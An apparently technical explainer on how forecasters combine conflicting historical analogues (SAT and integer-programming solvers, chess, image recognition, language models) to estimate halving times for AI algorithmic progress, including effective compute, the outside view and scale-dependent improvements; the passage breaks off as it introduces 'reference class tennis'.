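# Combining conflicting historical analogues when forecasting AI algorithmic progress

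## Forecasting algorithmic progress from other fields: the basic ideas

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that reduces the computation needed for a given result. A better chess program finds equally good moves with fewer calculations, and a better training method produces an equally capable language model with less computation. In artificial intelligence (AI), many estimates also count gains from better training data, so some researchers prefer the name "software progress". The pace of algorithmic progress affects how soon AI systems reach a given level of ability and how many organisations can afford to build them.

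The record of algorithmic progress in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, is short and patchy. Many forecasters therefore turn to analogue domains, which are fields where the pace of such progress has been measured, such as chess programs, optimisation solvers (software that searches for the best schedule, route or allocation), image recognition and older language models. The compute needed for a fixed result has halved in months in some of these fields but taken years to halve in others, so forecasters need a way to turn these figures into one prediction.

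### Compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or multiplication. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses when somebody runs it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines one model as more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less training or inference compute.

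Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. If a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods four times as efficient as those of a reference year, the effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is the amount of compute the older methods would have needed to train an equally capable model.

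Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, credit the idea to earlier work on image recognition and formalize it. They model better methods as increases in both model size and training data. After T years, N parameters are as effective as N·e^(aT) were at the start, and D tokens are as effective as D·e^(bT) were, where a and b are yearly rates. Effective compute is then 6ND·e^((a+b)T), so the overall rate of progress is a + b.

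This definition assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, which is not true of some methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. Epoch AI describes one of the paper's experiments, in which the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Because of such scale-dependent improvements, a rate of progress measured at one scale may not hold at another.

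### Halving times and yearly rates

The halving time, H, is the time in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half. If H stays constant, a task that needs C₀ of compute today will need C₀ × 2^(−t/H) after t months. Setting t to 12 gives the yearly factor by which efficiency improves:

yearly factor = 2^(12/H)

The same decline can be written as continuous growth in efficiency at a rate g per year:

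g = 12 ln 2 / H

Since 12 ln 2 is about 8.32, an 8-month halving time corresponds to a rate of 1.04. Economists call the unit a log point.

| Halving time H | Rate g per year | Yearly factor | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.08 | 8× | about 33,000× |
| 8 months | 1.04 | 2.8× | about 180× |
| 16 months | 0.52 | 1.7× | about 13× |
| 36 months | 0.23 | 1.26× | about 3× |

Published estimates come in all three forms, so they must be converted before they can be compared. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, for example, compares a guess of 4× a year with an estimate of 3× a year by restating them as halving times of 6 and about 7½ months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2–6× a year for algorithmic efficiency, which corresponds to halving times between 12 months and a little under 5.

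Halving times have to be converted to rates before they can be added. If better methods doubled the effective size of a model every 24 months and the effective size of its training data every 12 months, the compute needed for a fixed result would halve every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The same arithmetic applies when combining algorithmic progress with hardware growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar improves by about 1.5× a year and hardware investment grows by about 2.5× a year, which together have raised the compute of the largest training runs by about 4× a year. With algorithmic progress included, its conservative estimate is that effective compute grows by about 10× a year.

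The last column of the table shows why the choice of analogue matters. A result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP in five years if the compute required halved every 8 months, but still more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it halved every 36 months. If training compute also kept growing at 4× a year, effective compute would rise about 185,000-fold in the first case and about 3,200-fold in the second. Both halving times are within the range found in the analogue domains.

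Larger conclusions can also depend on the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a software-driven intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with no growth in computing hardware or human staff. His range for the rate runs from 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year, or halving times from about 20 months down to 4. An explosion occurred in none of his simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Learning this one rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all his other inputs together. Those percentages depend on his model, which leaves out some ways a shortage of compute could hold research back, but they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on a rate nobody has measured well.

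### Why forecasters borrow from other fields

Forecasters could instead measure progress at the frontier and extrapolate, but the record is short. Ho and colleagues covered 2012 to 2023, and only about 231 of the more than 400 language models they collected had the information the analysis required. People who study solvers can go back decades, and they can run old and new programs on the same machine.

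Secrecy limits the data further. An estimate needs each model's release date, capability and training compute, and Epoch AI notes that the compute figure is often unknown. Capability is also hard to measure, since models soon reach the top scores on most benchmarks (standard tests of ability). Data are scarcest for post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant or a reasoning system. For pre-training, the main phase before it, the error bars across estimates range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, which corresponds to halving times from seven years to six weeks.

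Some algorithmic progress is a trade secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the industry raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it studied, while developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for a given capability. With gaps that wide, an industry average may poorly describe the leading laboratory.

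The next few years of algorithmic progress may not resemble the last few. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Progress that arrives in a few large steps is hard to project from a short window, which may contain a step or miss one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may be another such step. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page describes them as an improvement as big as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. A field with a longer history has had time for more changes of method, so its average rate includes both the jumps and the slower years between them.

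### The outside view

The theory behind this kind of borrowing began with the psychology of planning. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year's work, he asked everyone to write down how much longer a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own estimate minutes earlier had been in line with the others, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or needed more than ten. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish the book.

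The team had forecast from the details of its own project, which is an inside view. The expert's second answer was an outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases, which are called the reference class. Kahneman treats the second answer's near-perfect accuracy as a fluke and doesn't count it as evidence for the method. The argument for the outside view is only that a well-chosen reference class puts the forecast in roughly the right range.

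Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explained why inside views of plans tend to be too optimistic, an error they named the planning fallacy. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs, the weather holds, and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be substantial, and people are poor at judging how such small chances add up. The record of past projects already includes the effects of mishaps, so a forecast based on it doesn't require anyone to foresee them.

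Their remedy has five steps. The forecaster selects a reference class, finds the distribution of its outcomes, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how predictable such cases are, and moves the estimate towards the class average. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, but books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The publisher believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. This gives a predictability of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

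Knowing something about a particular case narrows the range of uncertainty only slightly unless predictions correlate strongly with outcomes. If the correlation is ρ, the interval for the single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the interval for the whole class. At a correlation of 0.4, it is still 92% as wide, so a forecaster cannot ignore most of the spread in the class.

In the same paper, Kahneman and Tversky observe that projects in different technologies may look too unlike to compare by cost, but can be compared by the percentage each overran its budget. Halving times similarly allow comparisons between chess programs and language models, which have no common scale of performance. For forecasts with no direct record, such as Britain's future share of the market in a transport technology that hardly existed, Kahneman and Tversky suggest looking at the country's share across other advanced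 technologies and asking how this one is likely to compare. They also warn that choosing a reference class involves a trade-off, since a broader class offers more data but resembles the case less closely.

### Evidence that the outside view helps

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically. Later researchers did some of that evaluation. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5.

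In another of their experiments, 123 students predicted when they would complete a one-hour computer assignment. Students given no prompting finished an average of 1.3 days later than they had predicted. Recalling past assignments first made little difference (1.0 days). A third group also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits and described how that might happen, and their average delay fell to 0.1 days. But their typical miss, early or late, was about as large (1.9 days) as that of the unprompted students (1.8 days). Using the past record this way removed the optimism on average but didn't make individual forecasts more accurate.

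Planners of large projects took up the idea under the name reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg reports in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the American Planning Association endorsed it in April 2005, after a study of inaccurate demand forecasts for public works. In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared it on real projects with two standard types of method, one that simulates many ways a project could unfold and one that extrapolates from the project's cost and progress so far. Reference class forecasting did best at predicting both cost and time.

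The evidence from outside project management comes mostly from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the winning team's results. About an hour of training, which included the use of comparison classes, improved accuracy in all four years. Of the principles that trained forecasters reported using, only comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. That correlation relies on self-reports, and the questions were mostly geopolitical and resolved within a year. Kokotajlo concludes that the results do not directly show how well comparison classes work for long-range questions about AI, but he still recommends using them more than comes naturally.

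These tests also differ from the problem of forecasting algorithmic progress. There are many theses and railways of much the same kind to compare. A forecaster of frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen fields to draw on, each with its own way of measuring performance, and no past forecasts of the same type to check against. The outside view recommends starting from the record of similar cases, but it helps much less when those cases point to different answers.

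Forecasters have tried five ways of handling historical analogues that conflict. The first is to use only the rate from the field that looks most like frontier AI. The second is to keep several fields and give each a similarity weight, based on how closely it resembles frontier AI. The third is to pool the rates statistically, by averaging them or by combining whole probability distributions. The fourth, which is more cautious, is to start with a wide prior, a starting distribution broad enough to cover all the fields, and narrow it using direct measurements of language models. The fifth is to correct for investment, by estimating how much progress each field got from a given increase in research effort and applying that ratio to the effort now going into AI.

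## What each field's record shows, and how far the figures are comparable

Every method of combining analogues needs a halving time for each field, and researchers have measured these in different ways. Some run old and new programs on the same machine and compare how long they take. Others retrain old and new neural networks and count the operations each one needs to reach a set score. Where retraining would cost too much, researchers fit a curve to published results. These differences in method explain part of the variation in halving times between fields, and a forecaster has to separate that part from real differences in the pace of progress.

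### Solvers, games and textbook algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records from six areas of software. One was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding whether any combination of true and false values meets a set of logical conditions. Regular contests ran SAT solvers on fixed hardware and reused some problems from one contest to the next. In the contests from 2007 to 2011, performance rose by 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem. If these gains are treated as gains in speed, solving time halved every 5 to 14 years. Mixed integer programming, in which a solver looks for the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, improved much faster, with some programs roughly doubling in speed each year.

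The other areas have records in units that do not convert directly. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their game results. Go programs gained about one stone of handicap a year over three decades. Better hardware explained roughly half the progress in both games and in a set of physics simulations. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades, but computing power grew ten-thousand-fold in the same period, and Grace could not separate its effect from that of better algorithms. In machine learning she found only accuracy scores that rose by smaller and smaller amounts. She estimated that, overall, gains from algorithms had been 50–100% as large as gains from hardware.

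Converting a ratio like this into a halving time requires the hardware doubling time. If hardware doubles in speed every D months, and algorithms add p doublings for each hardware doubling, then the halving time is H = D/p. With hardware doubling every 24 months, the usual reading of Moore's law, Grace's range corresponds to halving times of 24 to 48 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites a later chess study by Tom Adamczewski, who kept the computer's clock speed fixed and found hardware about twice as important as software. On the same hardware assumption, p is about one half and H is about 48 months.

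*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared algorithmic and hardware progress directly by running solvers on old machines. According to Ho and colleagues, solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. Algorithms and hardware had therefore contributed about equally, so p is about 1. The halving time still depends on how fast hardware improved, and Moore's law may be a poor guide to that. Koch and colleagues (2022), in a study of solvers also summarised by Ho and colleagues, found that hardware became only about 20 times faster between roughly 2001 and 2020, a doubling every 53 months. At that rate, SAT solvers took more than four years to double in efficiency, against two years under Moore's law.

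Koch and colleagues also found that better algorithms made integer programming about 50 times faster over 19 years, and linear programming (the simpler problem without whole-number requirements) about 9 times faster. These gains correspond to average halving times of 40 and 72 months.

The earlier record shows much faster progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) plots results that Robert Bixby, then head of the solver company Gurobi, compiled on 1,892 integer programming problems. Across successive releases of two commercial solvers, speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000× speed-up between 1991 and 2015, excluding hardware, which is a doubling about every 15 months.

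Some of the gap between 13 and 40 months probably comes from how each study treats hard problems. Bixby recorded 30,000 seconds whenever a solver failed to finish, so problems the old solvers couldn't finish still counted in the total. A ratio of solving times can't include a problem the old program never solved, and those problems saw the largest gains. According to Ho and colleagues, the solving time for 62% of the problems in one recent benchmark fell from more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds, or at least 830-fold. Hernandez and Brown also point out that Bixby had a commercial reason to show large gains.

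There was probably a real slowdown as well. In linear programming, Bixby reported a speed-up of more than 1,000× between 1988 and 1995, which means solving time halved about every 8 months. Koch and colleagues found that halving took 72 months in the first two decades of this century. Differences in the choice of problems could explain some of this ninefold change in pace, but hardly all of it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total speed-up of integer programming since the early 2000s, including hardware gains, at between three and six orders of magnitude. Koch and colleagues' combined figure of 1,000× is at the bottom of that range.

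To avoid relying on a few famous successes, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, listed the problems that 57 textbooks treated as important, which gave them 113 families of algorithms. They traced each family's history through more than 1,137 research papers, and counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it gave an exact answer and lowered the worst-case number of steps as the input grows. For an input of a billion items, the median family improved by 28% a year, which halves the number of steps every 34 months. Nearly half the families barely improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, halving the steps in less than 3.5 months, because new algorithms replaced ones that needed an exponential number of steps with ones that needed far fewer.

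These yearly rates average over long gaps and sudden jumps. The typical family had only one or two improvements after its first algorithm. In 1971 alone, algorithms for building an optimal binary search tree (a structure for looking up stored items quickly) went from exponential to nearly linear time, and by Sherry and Thompson's measure no exact method has improved on that since.

### Image recognition, translation and language models

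Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. A model had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test set. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required halved every 16 months. Their rougher estimates for machine translation and the games of Go and Dota gave halving times between 25 days and 6 months.

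Erdil and Besiroglu used published results instead of retraining models. Using data on 124 vision models, they fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year. The year terms measure algorithmic progress. Nearly all of this progress came from better use of compute, and they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

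Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models, using a score for predicting the next word in standard test texts as the fixed level of performance. The preprint and the published version both give a halving time of about 8 months. The preprint's 95% interval is 5 to 14 months. The published abstract gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, but the body of the paper labels almost the same range, 1.7 to 22.5 months, a 95% interval. That range pools many versions of the statistical model. Ho and colleagues' preferred version alone gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. The top of the preprint's interval is about 3 times the bottom, compared with about 11 times for the published interval, so the choice between them will affect any forecast that weights fields by their precision.

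In the table, a star marks a halving time converted from a figure the study gives in another form. The conversions for chess, Go and physics simulation use a hardware doubling time of 24 months.

| Field and study | Years | Fixed quantity | Halving time | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers, Grace | 2007–2011 | Hardware and contest problems | 5–14 years* | Range across problem types |
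| SAT solvers, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider | 1999–2019 | Number of problems solved | 24–53 months* | Depends on the hardware trend |
| Chess, Grace | Four decades to 2013 | Elo rating | 24 months* | None; "very noisy" data |
| Chess, Adamczewski, cited by Erdil and Besiroglu | To 2022 | Clock speed | 48 months* | None |
| Go, Grace | Three decades to 2013 | Playing strength | 24 months* | None |
| Physics simulation, Grace | Varied | Simulation task | 24 months* | None |
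| Factoring, Grace | Two decades to 2013 | Nothing fixed; record size grew | No estimate | None |
| Integer programming, Grace | To 2013 | Hardware and problems | 12 months | None |
| Integer programming, Bixby's data in Hernandez and Brown | 21 years | Hardware and 1,892 problems | 13 months | None |
| Integer programming, *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* | 1991–2015 | Hardware | 15 months* | None |
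| Integer programming, Koch and colleagues, cited by Ho and colleagues | About 2001–2020 | Hardware and problems | 40 months* | None |
| Linear programming, Koch and colleagues, cited by Ho and colleagues | About 2001–2020 | Hardware and problems | 72 months* | None |
| Median textbook algorithm, Sherry and Thompson | 1940–2019 | Exact answer, a billion items | 34 months* | Near zero progress to under 3.5 months |
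| Image recognition, AlexNet level, Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | 79.1% top-five accuracy | 16 months | None |
| Image recognition, ResNet-50 level, Hernandez and Brown | 4 years | 92.9% top-five accuracy | 17 months | None |
| Translation, Hernandez and Brown | 3 years; 1 year | Translation score | 6 months; 4 months | None |
| Go (neural networks), Hernandez and Brown | 1 year | Playing strength | 4 months | None |
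| Dota, Hernandez and Brown | 2 months | Playing strength | 25 days | None |
| Image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Accuracy, from a fitted curve | 9 months | 4–25 months (95%) |
| Language models, preprint, Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Next-word prediction | 8 months | 5–14 months (95%) |
| Language models, published, Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Next-word prediction | 8 months | 2–22 months (90%) |

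### Short windows

The 25-day halving time for Dota is the most extreme entry in the table and one of the least informative. It compares two OpenAI training runs two months apart, the second of which needed a fifth of the compute. If OpenAI had found no further savings for five years, the same fivefold gain would have implied a halving time of 26 months. Another fivefold gain in that time would have made it 13 months. Hernandez and Brown say that their Go and Dota figures belong to a different regime from the others because they cover little time and reflect one group's work.

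The translation figures have a similar weakness. Both comparisons end with the Transformer, so they cover a short period chosen around one of the largest improvements in the field's history.

### The level of performance

Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted curve to calculate halving times for several accuracy targets. The halving time fell only from 7.7 to 6.7 months as the target rose from 60% to 80%, but it dropped to 0.67 months at 88%, close to the best models of the time. An old design's accuracy eventually levels off however much compute is added, so any new design that exceeds that level looks vastly more efficient.

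This effect appears mostly near the frontier. Hernandez and Brown used two image targets well below the frontier and found halving times of 16 and 17 months. Erdil and Besiroglu, who found faster progress, suggest that Hernandez and Brown's easy AlexNet target partly explains the difference. It can't explain much, because Erdil and Besiroglu's own curve gives a halving time of between 7 and 8 months at about AlexNet's accuracy, less than half of 16. Other differences between retraining and curve-fitting must account for most of the gap. The two results are also statistically compatible, since 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 4 to 25 months.

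Retraining has its own sources of error. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its designers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold gain instead of 44-fold, and a halving time of about 17 months. They also smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly the later models learn, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Over seven years, though, even a large error in the total changes the rate only moderately. A factor of two either way in the 44-fold gain would move the halving time to 13 or 19 months.

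Hernandez and Brown's method also does not count new abilities. AlexNet did something no earlier system could do, and matching it with older methods might have taken an enormous amount of compute. They argue that new abilities like this could represent gains of 100-fold or more, so they regard their figures as underestimates.

### Problem size and exact answers

Sherry and Thompson's median rate of improvement depends strongly on the size of the problem. It is 28% a year for a billion items, 15% for a million and 6% for a thousand, which gives halving times of 34 months, 5 years and 12 years. An algorithm whose number of steps grows more slowly with the input saves more on larger inputs. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the total improvement is 15-fold for a hundred items and about 4 million-fold for a hundred million.

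To apply these figures to language models, a forecaster has to choose a problem size, which has no obvious equivalent in training a network. The study also leaves out much of the progress in the other fields, because it would not count gains on realistic problems that leave the worst case unchanged, and such gains are common for SAT solvers and neural networks. Some of the gains it does count have no practical use. For example, one family of fast matrix multiplication methods has so much overhead that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them.

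### What counts as an algorithmic gain

Solver studies measure time on fixed hardware, while most neural network studies count operations. Software that keeps a chip busier reduces the time but not the number of operations. The price of training also depends on the price of computing. Entrants in the DawnBench contest cut the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, partly through cheaper computing and better use of hardware. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed to reach the same accuracy had fallen 10-fold over four years.

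Treating more efficient use of chips as algorithmic progress can lead to double counting. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and falls to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, they might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but multiplying that gain by the growth in chips would count the same compute twice. The essay gives this as a likely reason for part of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's guess of 4× a year.

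Another difference is that records for solvers and chess programs measure the compute needed to run a finished program, while most neural network records measure the compute needed for training. The little evidence available suggests this difference is unimportant. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run a model of fixed accuracy halved every 13 to 15 months, close to their figures for training.

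Data quality is a larger problem. ImageNet gives researchers a fixed set of training images, so the AlexNet comparison captures little of the gain from better data, whereas language models have no fixed training set. The essay gives the example of nanochat, an open project that reproduced the performance of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for about $73, against an original cost of about $43,000. It divides this 600-fold reduction into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from fitting software to hardware and 8× from better data. Over seven years, the gain from learning algorithms alone gives a halving time of 36 months. Including the software gain shortens this to 23 months, and including data as well shortens it to 13.

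The essay's author, who disclaims expertise in training language models, offers this split as one plausible guess. It shows how much the definition can matter, since the same project supports halving times that differ nearly threefold. The split may also help explain some very fast recent estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a halving time of about two months for later models reaching capabilities that others already had. Such models can draw on better data, including text written by stronger models.

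### Improvements that grow with scale

Scale-dependent improvements in neural networks raise a problem similar to the one Sherry and Thompson found with input size. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the saving as a function of compute. Suppose an old method reaches some performance with C operations, and a new method reaches it with C/f(C). If f is constant, the improvement does not depend on scale. If f rises with C, a test on small models understates the saving on large ones.

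They trained small Transformers and LSTMs, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, on web text. The Transformer's advantage of 6.3-fold at the smaller scale and 26-fold at the larger comes from these runs, though a revision of the paper gives 7.9 and 29. For each design they then fitted a power law to the excess loss, which is the prediction error above an estimated floor that no model can beat. It falls as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and as C^(−0.093) for the Transformer. Setting the two errors equal shows how the saving grows with the Transformer's compute:

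saving ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the saving by about 2.4. The saving would grow about 1,300-fold between 10¹⁵ and 10²³ FLOP, from 6.3 to roughly 8,000.

The other large scale-dependent improvement was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, put too much compute into larger models. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 increased model size and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from published formulas, not new training runs, and found that it approaches 10-fold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Ho and colleagues had estimated only 2- to 4-fold at the scale of the leading models of their day.

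Most of the other changes had little effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four later refinements of the Transformer together, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, although the effects measured one at a time multiply to 3.4. Replacing just one of several parts designed to work together seems to reduce efficiency disproportionately. Forecasters who multiply the gains reported for separate inventions will tend to overestimate progress.

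For 2012 to 2023, the paper accounts for a total gain of 6,930×. The two scale-dependent changes supply 2,700× of this, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. A 6,930× gain over 11 years implies a halving time of about 10 months, while a 2.6× gain over the same period implies one of about 8 years.

Even the 2.6 may include some scale-dependent progress, because it includes a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of this saving. One estimated it at 7-fold with 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold with 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the saving grows with compute.

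The gap between the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues and Ho and colleagues is larger than Gundlach and colleagues report. They compare their 6,930× with 22,000× and conclude that a factor of only 3.2 is missing, but Ho and colleagues calculated the 22,000× for 2014 to 2023. A halving time of 8 months sustained from 2012 to 2023 would give more than 90,000×, which leaves a factor of over 13 unexplained. Ho and colleagues are also wary of the 22,000× figure and say that no gain of even 10,000× appears anywhere in their data.

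### The choice of baseline

When savings depend on scale, the measured rate also depends on which old method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that keep the same design but are trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year (a halving time of 17 months) when measured against LSTMs. It doesn't grow when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the paper assumes a constant twofold saving over them.

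*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses this argument to dismiss the 8-month estimate as mostly a product of its method. The models in Ho and colleagues' data became larger over time, so the Transformer's growing advantage could appear in their fitted curve as a steady flow of new inventions. The essay estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, core learning algorithms have improved less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Ho and colleagues did test versions of their model in which the benefit of scale changed over time, but these predicted held-out results about as well as the version they preferred, so we can't tell from their data which description is right.

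For some purposes, the estimate is more than an artefact. If the extrapolation holds, an LSTM would have needed thousands of times as much compute to match a large Transformer trained in 2023. But the estimate does not give a halving time for the compute needed to reach one fixed result. The compute needed to match a small 2017 model fell once, when the Transformer arrived, and did not keep falling merely because other people trained larger Transformers.

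Using the paper's figures for 2017 to 2025, Forethought reports that efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers.

Image recognition may have the same problem to some degree. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature Transformer for images the same compute as a network from 1989, and it performed poorly. Nobody has divided the ImageNet record into scale-dependent and scale-independent parts as Gundlach and colleagues did for language.

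### From small experiments to 10²³ FLOP

The argument about scale depends on curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to training runs of roughly 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated about a millionfold. No LSTM has been trained at 10²³ FLOP to check the result against. Small changes in the fitted exponents also have large effects. The revision lowers the total for 2012 to 2023 to 3,360×, but if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485× or 35,860×. The effect on halving times is smaller, with a range of about 9 to 15 months around a central figure of 11.

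The LSTM baseline may also be poorly tuned, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues removed a standard technique called dropout from an LSTM, its loss improved from 6.5 to 5.9. Other untried settings might improve it further, and if they helped larger LSTMs most, the Transformer's advantage would grow more slowly with scale than the paper estimates. Similarly, researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent, a simple training method, worked much worse for Transformers than the usual one, until better settings closed most of the gap.

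Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture changes the benefit of scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that Transformers gained more from scale than LSTMs on speech data. They also cite Bansal and colleagues (2022), who compared Transformers with designs that mixed in LSTM parts and found little difference in how performance improved with data. Both results could be right, because adding data is different from adding compute. Gundlach and colleagues' qualitative conclusion is more secure than their totals, because the two scale-dependent changes supply most of the measured gain under all the alternative exponents they tried. Their experiments did not test the share due to better data.

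### Entries that fit on one scale

Two halving times are comparable only if both studies fix the task and the level of performance, exclude hardware gains, and cover enough years to include slow periods as well as jumps. Four fields have figures that meet these conditions. The halving time for integer programming was 13 to 15 months in the earlier period and about 40 months since 2001. It was 72 months for linear programming in the later period, 9 to 16 months for image recognition, and about 8 months for language models, though the language figure also reflects better data and growing scale. As continuous rates, these range from 0.12 log points a year for linear programming to 1.04 for language models. Differences in measurement could account for much of the gap between image recognition and language models, but probably not for the ninefold gap between language models and recent linear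 programming.

Chess and SAT solvers can be compared with them, but only as wide ranges, roughly 24 to 48 months for chess and 24 to 53 for SAT, because their figures depend on an assumed rate of hardware progress. Grace's slower SAT figure covers only four years and a changing set of contest problems. Her Go and physics figures are rough shares of total progress, and the factoring record has no usable estimate. The neural network results for Go and Dota cover too little time. Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families show how widely progress varies between problems, but they need a separate scale because their rates depend on input size, which has no equivalent in training a model.

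The remaining entries also overlap. Both image recognition studies measure progress on ImageNet over nearly the same years, and Bixby's benchmark covers the same commercial solvers as the 780,000× figure for much of the same period. The Transformer's arrival led to both the translation result and a large part of the language model result. A forecaster who treats each row as a separate field would count some discoveries twice.

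The eight-month figure for language models is also conditional, since it describes a period when training compute grew several-fold a year. For a forecast that assumes training runs stop growing, Forethought's 13 months is closer to the right quantity, but it applies to runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP and depends almost entirely on one change of architecture.

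## Arguing over a single reference class

The simplest way to handle conflicting analogues is to choose one field and adopt its halving time. A forecaster who chooses integer programming since 2001 would expect the compute needed for a fixed result to halve every 40 months. This method is quick and gives a definite number, but it provides no way to choose between the fields when a second forecaster prefers another one for equally sensible reasons.

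### The origin of "reference class tennis"

Reference class tennis is a dispute in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. The term comes from a long argument about self-improving AI, mainly between MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and economist Robin Hanson.

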